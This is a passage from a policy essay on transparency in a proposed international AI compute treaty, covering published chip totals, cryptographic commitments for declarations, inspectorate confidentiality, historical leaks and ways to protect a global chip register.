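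More detailed totals, such as provincial ones, make the subtraction easier. Guizhou, a province in southwest China, had more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025 and 50 data centers built or under construction, according to China Daily (2026). Jiangsu, on the east coast, had 88 EFLOPS in 284 data centers, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). The average is about 3 EFLOPS per site in Guizhou and 0.3 in Jiangsu, which suggests that Guizhou is the better place to look for large clusters. One new campus would also stand out more in Guizhou's total than in China's.

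When a few companies own most of a country's chips, a published total can also let one company estimate how many another owns. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a country with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, company A might own 600,000, company B 300,000 and several small firms the rest. B could subtract its own chips from the published total and learn that A has at most 700,000, which is within 17 percent of the true number.

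Statistical offices have a test for this, often called the p-percent rule. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe to publish when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

The left side is the amount the small firms own, which is the only part of the total besides A's share that B does not know. In the example, it is 100,000. If p is 20, the right side is 120,000, so the office would withhold the total. If p is 10, the right side is 60,000, so the office would publish it.

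Under the European regulation's simpler safeguard, the Commission may publish an average for a type or size of data center only if at least three sites contribute to it. National totals for power, energy and water have no such minimum, so if a country had only one reporting data center, its national total would be that site's own figure. A minimum of three would not solve the problem of companies A and B, since their country has more than three owners.

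### What protecting the total costs

Statistical offices have several ways to make a total less revealing, and each makes it less useful:

- Rounding. If the government rounds both totals to the nearest 100,000, each may be off by 50,000 and the increase by 100,000. The estimate for the new campus becomes 250,000 ± 120,000, no better than the satellite estimate. The public would still see the country's overall growth, but a hidden stock of 40,000 chips could disappear in the rounding.
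- Bands. If the government says only that the total is between two and four million, nobody can calculate the size of the campus. But the country could almost double its capacity without any visible change. Bands work best for countries with little to declare. Belgium, for example, reports some categories of plutonium as "not zero, but less than 50 kg".
- Delay. Publishing the total six months late keeps a saboteur from learning the size of a campus while it is filling up. The subtraction still works afterwards, and other governments get the news too late to respond quickly.
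- Suppression. The government can withhold a total that would expose one site or company. If it also publishes regional figures, it usually has to withhold at least two, because readers could recover a single missing region by subtracting the others from the national total. For a country with one dominant company, the price may be the whole national figure.

Publishing totals once a year instead of every month also helps hide the size of individual campuses. Several may open between two totals, and readers can then calculate only their combined size. These protections matter less in the United States, where outsiders already have estimates for the largest companies and campuses, than in a country with a single large site.

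### Would a public total reassure people or start a race?

A national total is weak evidence that a country is obeying limits on training. It could rise because more people are using chatbots, or stay flat while a company trains a dangerous model. Two million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft's ban begins, in less than ten minutes. Most AI computing probably does not go to the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI used only about half of its capacity for research and training in 2025.

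A published national compute total is mainly useful to the public as a rough check on the register, because outsiders can compare it with chip sales. National counts by chip type would make that comparison more precise, but they would also reveal more about which chips a country has and how it got them.

The risk is that governments will treat the total as a score. New START capped the forces it counted, so a high number of warheads was something to reduce. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not cap national computing capacity, so a high number would not break any rule and might look like an achievement. Chinese officials already use their figures this way. The National Data Administration's report for 2025 presents China's capacity as the second largest in the world, and the government of Jiangsu advertises its rank among the provinces. In 2020, when China's total for all computing was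 135 EFLOPS, a Chinese white paper translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, described computing power as a new focus of global strategic competition.

None of this proves that publishing totals causes countries to build more. Companies have strong commercial reasons to buy chips, and a rival government inside the treaty would already see the figure in the confidential tier. New START's published totals leave out reserve warheads, so they can hardly have caused the Russian fear that Kristensen described after the second release in 2011. He warned that the United States could load several thousand reserve warheads onto its missiles while Russia had no such option, and that this was driving worst-case planning in Russia for a new heavy missile. Publication would mostly add pressure from people who do not see the confidential data, such as legislators, companies seeking subsidies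 and governments outside the treaty.

Keeping totals secret would not prevent rankings either. A graphic by Voronoi (2025) puts the United States at 39.6 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates at more than 23 million, which together is more than three times Stanford's estimate for the whole world. The Emirati figure supposedly comes from 188,000 chips, so each would have to equal more than 120 H100s. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a vendor's ranking with nearly the same American figure, used Epoch AI's list of clusters and may have included some that were only planned. A government that believed these numbers might think it was much further behind than it was, and an official total would correct the mistake.

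Governments could discourage people from treating the total as a score by publishing it beside the share of capacity that inspectors have checked. A country with two million H100-equivalents, 95 percent of them inspected, would then have a better record to point to than a country with three million, 40 percent of them inspected. If a treaty capped national capacity, the total would also measure compliance, as New START's totals did.

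| What is public | Verification value | Public reassurance | Targeting risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad band | Very low | Low | Very low | Very low |
| A rounded yearly total | Low to moderate | Moderate | Very low in large countries, higher where one site dominates | Very low |
| An exact yearly total | Low to moderate | Little more than a rounded total | Low in large countries, higher where one site dominates | Low |
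| Exact monthly or regional totals | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

Publishing a rounded national total each year gives the public most of the benefit of disclosure at little risk. Each government could count all the AI chips on its territory, including idle and military ones, and publish the figure about six months later with its coverage and counting rules. Countries with large holdings abroad could add a total based on ownership rather than location, as Japan does for plutonium. Where one site or company accounts for most of a country's capacity, publishing a range would be safer.

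## Can a public figure be checked without opening the confidential file?

Suppose a government announces that it has 250,000 AI chips. The other treaty parties can check that figure by adding up the entries in the full register, but journalists and governments outside the exchange see only the announcement. A rival party that noticed a mismatch might have its own reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the register would let outsiders check the figure themselves, but it would also show thieves where the small sites are.

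A third option is for the government to publish a cryptographic commitment for every entry, which is a code that fixes the entry without revealing it. The government cannot change the entry afterwards, but it can choose to reveal it in part, after a delay, or never. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) reports that the physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 using such codes to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

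### How to fix an entry without showing it

The simplest commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash, often 256 bits long. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly work out the text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. A government could publish the hash of "Site 17: 8,000 chips" and reveal the text a year later. Anyone could then hash the text and compare the codes. If the government had changed 8,000 to 12,000, the codes would not match.

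A bare hash does not protect an entry that people can guess. An outsider who knows the format could hash the entry for every number from 0 to 200,000, which takes a laptop less than a second, and see which code matches. The government therefore adds a long random value before hashing:

commitment = H(random value, entry)

A random value of 256 bits creates far too many combinations to try. To open the commitment, the government reveals both the entry and the random value. Perry and Zhukov give every field its own random value, so that a government can reveal a location, for example, without revealing the quantity.

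A tree of hashes combines many commitments into one code. Take four sites whose commitments are a, b, c and d:

1. The government hashes them in pairs, which gives e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d).
2. It hashes the two results together and publishes only this last code, the root: H(e, f).
3. To open the third site for inspection, it gives the inspectors that site's entry and random value, plus the codes d and e.
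4. The inspectors compute c, then f, then the root, and compare it with the published one.

If the roots match, the site was in the original declaration. The inspectors learn nothing about what the other three entries contain. Larger registers need only a few more codes, because each extra code doubles the number of sites the tree can hold. Opening one site takes 7 codes in a register of 100 sites and 20 in a register of a million.

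### The nuclear escrow

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a tree of this kind designed for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites early in any talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a target map if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start but hand over only the root, which its diplomats could carry on a piece of paper. It would then reveal one site at a time as the talks progressed, and inspectors would check each one.

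Entries could have layers. The first might give the facility's type and coordinates. The second might give the number of warheads and the amounts of plutonium and uranium, and North Korea could keep this layer closed until shortly before an inspection. The inspectors would also supply a random number for each entry, to prove that North Korea had not prepared the commitment before receiving the number.

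Philippe and colleagues also wanted outsiders to be able to ask about places that might be missing from the list. They laid a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, about one nautical mile apart from north to south, and gave each point an entry in the tree. Most entries would hold a commitment to "nothing here", since they expected only 100 to 200 real sites. If the United States suspected a certain valley, it could send the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the valley was in the declaration. If it was, inspectors would visit later as planned; otherwise, they would make a special inspection.

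The same grid over a rectangle covering mainland China would have about eight million points, and opening one of them would take 24 codes, less than a kilobyte. But an AI treaty would have to change two details. One grid point covers more than two square kilometers, which in a city could include several data centers, so the entries would have to identify buildings. The wait before a planned inspection would also have to be short, because 1,000 H100 chips could complete in 12 days a training run that the draft treaty bans.

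Chips also move between sites, but the North Korean plan assumes a freeze on such movement, monitored by satellite. Perry and Zhukov's system for tracking warheads allows for movement. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner sends a commitment to a new record. The new record contains the code of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new record follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a plausible time, without revealing anything else. At agreed intervals, the other side can pick records and ask to see certain fields.

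Perry, Zhukov and their colleagues showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. In tests on a rented cloud server, preparing and generating one proof took about 37 minutes, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. At that speed, a country generating one proof per chip for 300,000 chip deliveries a year would need about 21 such servers running all year. Most of the computation comes from using both an American and a Russian hash function, so that neither country has to trust the other's standard. A function designed for such proofs would need less than a hundredth of the steps.

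### How to prove a total

Ordinary hashes scramble numbers, so nobody can add up hashed entries. Another type of commitment preserves addition. The parties agree on a mathematical group in which multiplying is easy but working out an unknown exponent is infeasible, and on two fixed elements of it, g and h. To commit to a number m, a government picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^m × h^r

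Cryptographers call this a Pedersen commitment. Suppose a country has three sites, with 120,000, 80,000 and 50,000 chips, and chooses the random numbers a, b and c:

| Site | Chips (thousands), secret | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | g^120 × h^a |
| East | 80 | g^80 × h^b |
| South | 50 | g^50 × h^c |
| Product of all three | 250 | g^250 × h^(a+b+c) |

Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so the product of the three commitments is a commitment to 250. The government announces the total, 250, and the sum a + b + c. Anyone can compute g^250 × h^(a+b+c), multiply the three published commitments, and check that the results agree. This reveals nothing about how the 250,000 chips are divided, beyond what readers can infer from the total. The government can also hide how many sites it has by including extra commitments whose value is zero.

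The treaty could tie the public total to the confidential file by counting an entry as declared only if it opens one of the published commitments. A government that gave its treaty partners one set of numbers and the public another would then fail one of the two checks. A university or a government outside the treaty could do the public calculation with free software and without anyone's permission, though few citizens would.

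The treaty would have to fix two weaknesses in the method. First, nobody can be allowed to know the number x for which h = g^x. A government that knew x could open its commitment to 250 as 300 by subtracting 50/x from the random part. The parties can prevent this by deriving g and h from a hash of an agreed public phrase, so that no one can choose x.

Second, a government could commit to a negative number. If it added a fictitious fourth site with −100, the product would open correctly as 150, and the total would be 100,000 chips too low. Because a commitment to −100 looks like any other, each entry needs a proof that it is not negative. For example, the government can write the entry in binary, where 120 is 64 + 32 + 16 + 8, and commit to each digit separately. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed entry. With ten digits,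 the entry must lie between 0 and 1,023, which rules out −100.

All of this depends on the cryptography remaining unbroken. Philippe and colleagues cite SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers produced two PDF documents with the same hash. Negotiators therefore could not safely assume that a standard choice would last for decades. If someone broke the mathematics behind Pedersen commitments, a government could change its old figures, but the entries would stay secret because every possible number fits the same commitment with some value of r. For hash trees, Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions and making new commitments if the old ones come into doubt.

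### False entries and hidden sites

A correct proof shows only that the figures are consistent with each other. If the northern site holds 120,000 chips but the government commits to 60,000, it can still produce a valid proof of a false total of 190,000. It can also leave a hidden site out of the tree, or commit to "nothing here" for that site's place in the grid. Inspectors therefore still have to count chips at the sites they open and visit suspicious places that the register leaves empty.

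Commitments do make these inspections more useful. If inspectors count 120,000 chips at a site where the government's opened commitment shows 60,000, the government cannot claim the inspectors have an old version of the file. If they find a hidden site, the government cannot add it to the register afterwards and blame a clerical delay. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives a state a reason to make its first declaration complete. The argument is convincing for large sites, but weaker for a cluster of 1,000 chips that nobody is likely to find.

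### How ready are confidential checks on computing?

Inventories are easier to check because an inspector can count chips. Proving what the chips computed without exposing the model, the code or the customers' data is much harder. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expected that states could get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

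Harack and colleagues propose that a data center commit to its code, data and results as it works. The operator would later supply the originals to a neutral data center. Both sides would secure that center, as they would the small clusters Baker and colleagues describe. Computers there would check the originals against the commitments, then test whether the work followed the rules.

The commitments could come from the AI chips. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed environment and certifies what ran. But *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that this requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer. American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues also cite a count by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies. Hardware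 flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

Devices on the network cables would avoid replacing the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe one that hashes everything entering or leaving a data center and sends the inspectors only the hashes. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of the light signal, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sent nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would not cover undeclared data centers. It also would not stop a hidden computation inside a monitored one, but it is meant to make it infeasible to send the results out secretly over the monitored cables.

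The inspectors would still need computers to examine the originals. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that each side bring its own computers and compare results. It advises against trying to build an advanced chip that both countries trust, because nuclear researchers spent three decades on shared electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. An attacker can also sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect with an electron microscope.

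In Cankaya's plan, the inspected country, the inspecting country and a third party would each place a small cluster, sealed off from its surroundings, inside the inspected data center. Each cluster would rerun a sample of the declared work, and no verdict would be released until all three agreed. The fast AI chips doing the rerun would not receive the operator's declared result, so a compromised chip could not simply copy it. Both countries would need to inspect and trust only simple parts such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if rival blocs could not agree on an enclosure for verification hardware, each could build its own, and one enclosure could be placed inside the other.

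Much of this has been proposed but not built. Cankaya lists basic questions that engineers have yet to answer, including what traffic flows in and out of an AI data center, how to install and power the devices securely, and how a device could raise an alarm that a hostile government could not suppress. The two governments would also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was a violation or a technical fault. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the three clusters, but Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they mature.

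A government could therefore use existing cryptography to publish a tree root and a proven total with its first chip register, several years before it could prove much about its training runs.

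## Who may publish, and what happens if confidential data leaks?

Cryptographic commitments let a government choose when to open its own entries, but they do not stop another party from publishing an entry it has seen, or a thief from stealing the file. A treaty therefore needs rules on who may publish what and on how readers of the confidential tier must store it.

### Three default rules

Suppose the United States and China exchange chip counts, and Washington wants the figures to be public while Beijing does not. What the public sees depends on the treaty's default rule:

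| Default rule | If China does nothing | If China objects |
|---|---|---|
| Open unless a party objects to release of its data | Both countries' counts | The American count |
| Closed unless all parties agree | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each party may publish its own data | The American count | The American count |

START applied the first rule to some notifications, such as those about mobile missiles leaving their bases. New START applied the second rule to what a party had learned about the other side, and the third to information about its own forces.

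Once China objects, the first and third rules give the same result. But under the first rule, a secretive government has to send an objection before the deadline, and the other party learns that it did, while under the third it doesn't have to do anything.

In 2003 the board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) decided that publication of its staff's regular reviews of members' economies would be "voluntary but presumed", according to *IMF Decides Against Mandatory Disclosure of Article IV Reports* (2003). The IMF expected to publish each report within 30 days of the board's meeting and would remind a government that had not decided, but it would not publish without the government's explicit consent. The default was therefore less open than it sounds, because a government could keep a report closed by staying silent, whereas START's rule treated silence as consent.

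Under an open default, a government that fears missing a deadline may insist on declaring less. Negotiators could limit this by applying the open default only to a short list of low-risk figures, such as rounded national totals, and keeping everything else closed.

They would also have to define a party's "own" data. If an American company has chips in Malaysia, the United States could count them as its own and publish a figure that Malaysia wanted to keep secret. The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), suggest a solution. The agency's board may publish summarized lists of the items under inspection, but it may publish more only if "all States directly concerned agree". For the chips in Malaysia, a similar rule would require the consent of the American and Malaysian governments,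 but not of the other parties.

### What changes with twenty parties?

Unanimity becomes much harder to reach as a treaty grows. If each party independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a release, two parties will both agree about 90 percent of the time, twenty will all agree about 36 percent of the time, and a hundred will all agree less than 1 percent of the time. A rule that lets any objector block the whole release has the same problem. If an objection covers only the objector's own data and one government out of twenty objects, the other nineteen governments' figures can still be published.

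Those nineteen sets can reveal the twentieth if the technical body also publishes a world total. Suppose the total is 20 million H100-equivalents and the nineteen governments' published figures add up to 17.6 million. Anyone can work out that the remaining country has 2.4 million. The body could therefore publish a world total only when every country publishes its own figure or at least three withhold theirs. If only two withheld theirs, each could work out the other's.

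The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave decisions about publication to the two strongest members, the United States and China. Each would have a veto over the technical body and could presumably use it to block a release about any country. France would have no veto, so it could not block a release even of its own figures.

Some exchanges should probably stay confidential regardless of the parties' views on publicity. START's list of permanently confidential items, in the annex published by the US State Department, includes requests to convene the joint commission that dealt with compliance. This confidentiality allowed one government to ask the other about a suspicious activity without accusing it publicly.

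### Does silence give a country away?

A treaty may not need to force anyone to publish if readers assume the worst about whoever stays silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in 1981 for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. It might also apply to AI. Suppose inspectors have checked 95, 85, 70, 50 and 30 percent of the computing capacity in five countries, and each government may publish its own percentage.

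1. If nobody publishes, outsiders who know only the average assume that each country is at 66 percent. The governments at 95, 85 and 70 do better by publishing.
2. Outsiders now assume that the two silent countries average 40 percent, so the government at 50 publishes too.
3. Only the country at 30 percent is left, and its silence tells readers that it is the worst of the five.

The reasoning holds only if readers know that every government has a figure, can trust the published figures, and agree on which figures are bad. Publishing must also have few drawbacks for the government.

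The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful test because each member chooses whether to publish its yearly report online or restrict it to other members. The convention has no inspectorate. Members have exchanged these reports since 1987, and the reports now cover high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The United States has published its reports since 2010, while Russia and China have generally kept theirs restricted. In recent years only about half of the members have submitted a report, and fewer than half of those reports have been public.

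Silence is not embarrassing enough to make many more governments publish, partly because so many are silent for dull reasons. A small country may have no biodefense program and nobody with time to fill in the forms, so a missing report is weak evidence of anything. Published reports are weak evidence too, because nobody checks them. The Soviet Union submitted reports while running a huge secret weapons program, which Russia admitted in 1992.

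A government's silence is more informative in a small group whose members usually publish. Analysts noticed when China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium, because few countries publish these reports and China had done so before. An AI treaty that began with a few countries with large computing capacity would resemble the plutonium group more than the Biological Weapons Convention. Readers could still misinterpret a government's silence. For example, China might withhold its chip counts to hide smuggled chips while obeying every limit on training.

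### Release after a fixed delay

If the treaty set a date for data to become public, the parties would not have to argue over each release. START did this for most notifications with a three-month delay. The IAEA tried something similar with its board's documents, with poor results.

In 1996 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board decided to release most of its documents after two years. In April 2015, McIntosh and Burr reported in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that the board had released very few of them. Even the text of the 1996 policy was secret. People with experience at the agency blamed caution, a shortage of staff, fear that outsiders would misunderstand technical material, and member states' right to ask for confidentiality. Researchers had found records of the board's meetings in American and British archives, although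 the same records were closed in Vienna.

The word "most" let officials decide which documents qualified, and readers still had to request those documents. An AI treaty could avoid both problems by having each government submit a public version with its confidential declaration. The technical body would post the public version automatically on a fixed date, unless the government gave a written reason for a limited extension.

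### How inspectorates keep secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handles declarations from 193 member states, many of which concern private factories. Its basic confidentiality rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it marks it so, or if the director-general judges that a leak could do damage. The OPCW may publish general information about how the convention is working, but it needs a state's consent to publish anything about that state.

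In the policy that puts the annex into practice, OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information by the harm a leak would do:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some damage | General reports on verification |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans for inspections |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples, site plans, customer lists |

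A state may assign its own declarations to any of the three levels. If it sets no end date, the classification lasts indefinitely, and the organization needs the state's written consent to lift it.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a document's classification level determines how readers must protect it, but not who may read it. All members routinely receive one another's declarations, however secret, because each must be able to judge whether the others are complying. The IAEA's rules from the 1960s bar the agency from passing what it learns to any other state, apart from what its board needs, so most governments have to rely on the agency's conclusions. The chemical system gives more governments a chance to notice a false declaration, but it also has more places from which a document can leak.

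The OPCW annex also sets rules for staff. They must keep secrets even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that run for five years beyond their employment. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its territory. Inspectors may not record things they see by accident that are unrelated to compliance. Under the 2017 policy, they may also have to change clothes or leave parts of their equipment behind, because dust or a trace of a chemical on a sleeve could reveal a production process.

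If confidential data leaks, the director-general investigates. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. A special commission handles disputes between a state and the organization. But the organization is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret this way can't recover the loss from the organization.

More intrusive inspections require stricter secrecy. When the IAEA gained new powers under its Additional Protocol in the late 1990s, it was also updating its confidentiality rules, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute.

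### The draft AI treaty's rules

Scher and colleagues apply their strictest protections to training runs. The technical body's staff would see the training code and data only under supervision, with a log of who had looked at what. They could read the material at the training site or through a secure system approved by the body. Inspectors could not take away data or electronic storage devices.

Other clauses in the draft weaken this protection. The technical body could demand copies of a model during and after training, including the finished version. The inspectors' organization might therefore have the model on its servers, and a thief would probably prefer the model to the training data that inspectors could not carry away. It would be safer to test models at the developer's site or in the jointly secured clusters described by Baker and colleagues.

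The draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" any of it. This conflicts with the draft's protection for whistleblowers, whose names the body may disclose only when strictly necessary. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data center, a literal reading would require the body both to keep the engineer's name secret and to send Beijing the whole report. The treaty would need an explicit exception for whistleblowers' identities.

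### Keeping declarations out of disclosure requests

A treaty's secrecy rules bind governments, but journalists can request government files under national law. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified documents and trade secrets. A declaration that a university has 200 chips in a certain basement might be neither. Legislators would therefore need to exempt treaty declarations explicitly, as the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention does for confidential business information.

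The exemption should cover the declaration but not older public records. Otherwise a company could hide a building permit or a record of turbine emissions by attaching it to a treaty form. The law would also have to apply to state and local agencies, which the federal act does not cover, and to contractors who handle the forms. Courts and legislative committees would still need access to the declarations, under their own secrecy rules, so that officials could not use the treaty to hide their mistakes.

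Companies may want a say in what information is sent abroad. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, a company that wants special handling for sensitive information bound for the IAEA must identify the passage and explain its reasons in full. The regulator then weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with inspectors. An AI law could copy this procedure, which lets companies make their case but not veto a disclosure.

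Every government that receives the register would need similar laws. As the IAEA's board records show, a document closed at headquarters may be open in a member's archives, and people who want it will request it wherever the law allows the most access.

### When secrecy failed, or seemed to

The best-documented case of a government using an inspectorate for its own intelligence work is the United States in Iraq. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to reporters that US spies had worked under cover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons programs. In March, press reports described American eavesdropping equipment hidden in the inspectors' monitoring system, apparently without the UN's knowledge.

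It is less certain how much the inspectors' information contributed to the American and British air strikes of December 1998. The targets included buildings used by Saddam Hussein's guards and security services, which inspectors had investigated. The former inspector Scott Ritter and the military analyst William Arkin argued that the target list drew on what the teams had learned. Their claim is plausible, but the two governments had other sources, and no public record shows where the information on each target came from. Iraq did not let UN inspectors back in until November 2002. By then, the UN had replaced the commission with one that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments.

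Iran's accusations are much weaker evidence of a leak. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. Iranian officials accused the agency and its director general, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the way for the attack and passing confidential information to Israel. Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents. The agency rejected the accusations, and the public evidence does not establish that its files helped the attackers.

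The locations of the main sites had been public for years, so Israel and the United States hardly needed a leak to find them. The IAEA's reports on Iran were also an exception to its usual secrecy. McIntosh and Burr describe one from February 2015 that reached the press weeks before its official release. But the accusation had consequences even without proof. Iran suspended cooperation within weeks, and the agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

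The attack on the OPCW came from outside. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in The Hague. Their rented car, parked beside the organization's headquarters, had equipment in its trunk for breaking into wireless networks. The organization was then working on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England and on a suspected chemical attack in Syria. The Netherlands expelled the four and, that October, made the case public. Russia denied that they were there to hack anything. There is strong evidence of an attempted break-in, but none that the officers obtained any data.

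### Protecting a register of the world's AI chips

A central chip register would be more tempting to steal than most of what the OPCW holds. At 200 bytes per chip, a list of 20 million chips would take up 4 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Its small size makes it harder to protect than a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. If a monitored cable could send only one megabit per second out of the building, copying out the model would take about 93 days, but copying out the whole register would take about nine hours.

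Intruders also have better tools than they did in 2018. In the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy tests, the quickest break-in cost about $50 of computing. A real, defended register should be harder to reach, but cheap AI lets an attacker try many times. If each attempt cost $50 and had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would cost $5,000 and have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, although alert defenders might notice long before the hundredth.

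Encryption alone is not enough to protect the register, because a spy could copy the encrypted data today and wait for someone to break the cipher. The weaknesses that AI models found in widely used cryptography in 2026 make this more plausible. The register's main copy should therefore be on computers with no outside connection, though a bribed or careless employee could still leak it.

The number of copies matters as well. The draft creates at least three, because the technical body, Washington and Beijing would each have the full register. If each copy has an independent 5 percent chance of theft in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

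1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent

and over five years it rises to 54 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but extra copies raise the risk whatever the true figure is.

Negotiators could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting less data. A technical body cannot leak training code it never receives. Baker and colleagues point out that a compliance test could in principle output only a yes or no, which matters because even a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm. For usage data, they suggest storing only a random sample, or deleting records after a few days if nothing looks wrong. A chip register is harder to trim, because inspectors need the serial numbers to trace missing chips.

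Splitting the storage would keep the detail, but no holder's share would reveal anything about a site by itself. Suppose a site has 8,000 chips. The government picks a random number below a million, say 731,204, and gives it to one holder. It gives 276,796 to a second holder. The two numbers add up to 1,008,000, and dropping the million leaves 8,000. If every site's entry is split this way, each holder can also add up its own numbers, and the two sums together give the national total without anyone seeing a single site's figure.

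With only two holders, either could block an inspection by refusing to cooperate. A related method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, makes three shares, any two of which are enough. At the same 5 percent risk per holder, the chance that thieves get at least two shares in one year is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent

compared with 14 percent for three full copies. Fresh shares each year would make old stolen ones useless. But the United States and China would have to give up their complete copies and request entries one at a time, which the draft's ban on filtering does not allow for.

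The most sensitive material could stay on site. The OPCW annex lets inspectors keep photographs and plans locked up at the inspected plant. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read power-meter logs at the data center, under its owner's supervision, as the IAEA does with its devices.

One proposal would let employees check a confidential declaration. The operator loads the relevant entries onto a computer in a room that both sides guard. An employee reads them while representatives of both sides watch from where they cannot see the screen. The employee can later tell the inspectors in private if something is false. A technician who knew how many chips a hall held could spot a false declaration without the declared figure becoming public.

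| Method | What a thief at headquarters gets | Drawback for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Full central register | Everything | None while the file is secure |
| Less data collected | A shorter file | Missing chips are harder to trace |
| Register split among three holders | One unreadable share | Two holders must cooperate on every request |
| Documents kept at the sites | Little beyond a list of sites | They depend on the host to let them in |

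Different kinds of data suit different methods. A split register would work for locations, counts and serial numbers, which inspectors need to compare across sites. Training code, site diagrams and test outputs could stay at the sites, with published commitments to show whether anyone had altered them.

### If a party stops exchanging data

If the host government denied access to the sites, documents kept there would be out of reach. New START shows what the other side and the public would still know. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, it said it would keep to the limits but stopped sending data. The last Russian totals, for September 2022, were 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit.

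In May 2023 the United States used its right to publish its own figures to release new totals. It urged Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. American intelligence could still watch missile bases and submarines by satellite, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. By January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit during 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The public had no newer official Russian figure to compare with that judgment.

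A frozen AI register would lose its value much faster. At the growth rate in China's official figures, a complete Chinese register from June 2025 would have covered only about 36 percent of the country's capacity a year later. Satellites would show the largest new sites, and sales records would show some of the imported chips, but neither would reveal what the chips were computing or how many Chinese-made chips had gone into small buildings.

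The parties could agree in advance that if one of them stops exchanging data, the last national totals become public. This would give other governments a common starting point and slightly discourage the parties from stopping. Serial numbers and the addresses of small sites should stay secret even after the treaty ends, because thieves could still use them. The main text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* has no clause that extends its secrecy rules beyond its expiry, so an AI treaty would need to add one. Its parties could also promise to destroy one another's data on leaving, but nobody could verify that a government had deleted every copy.
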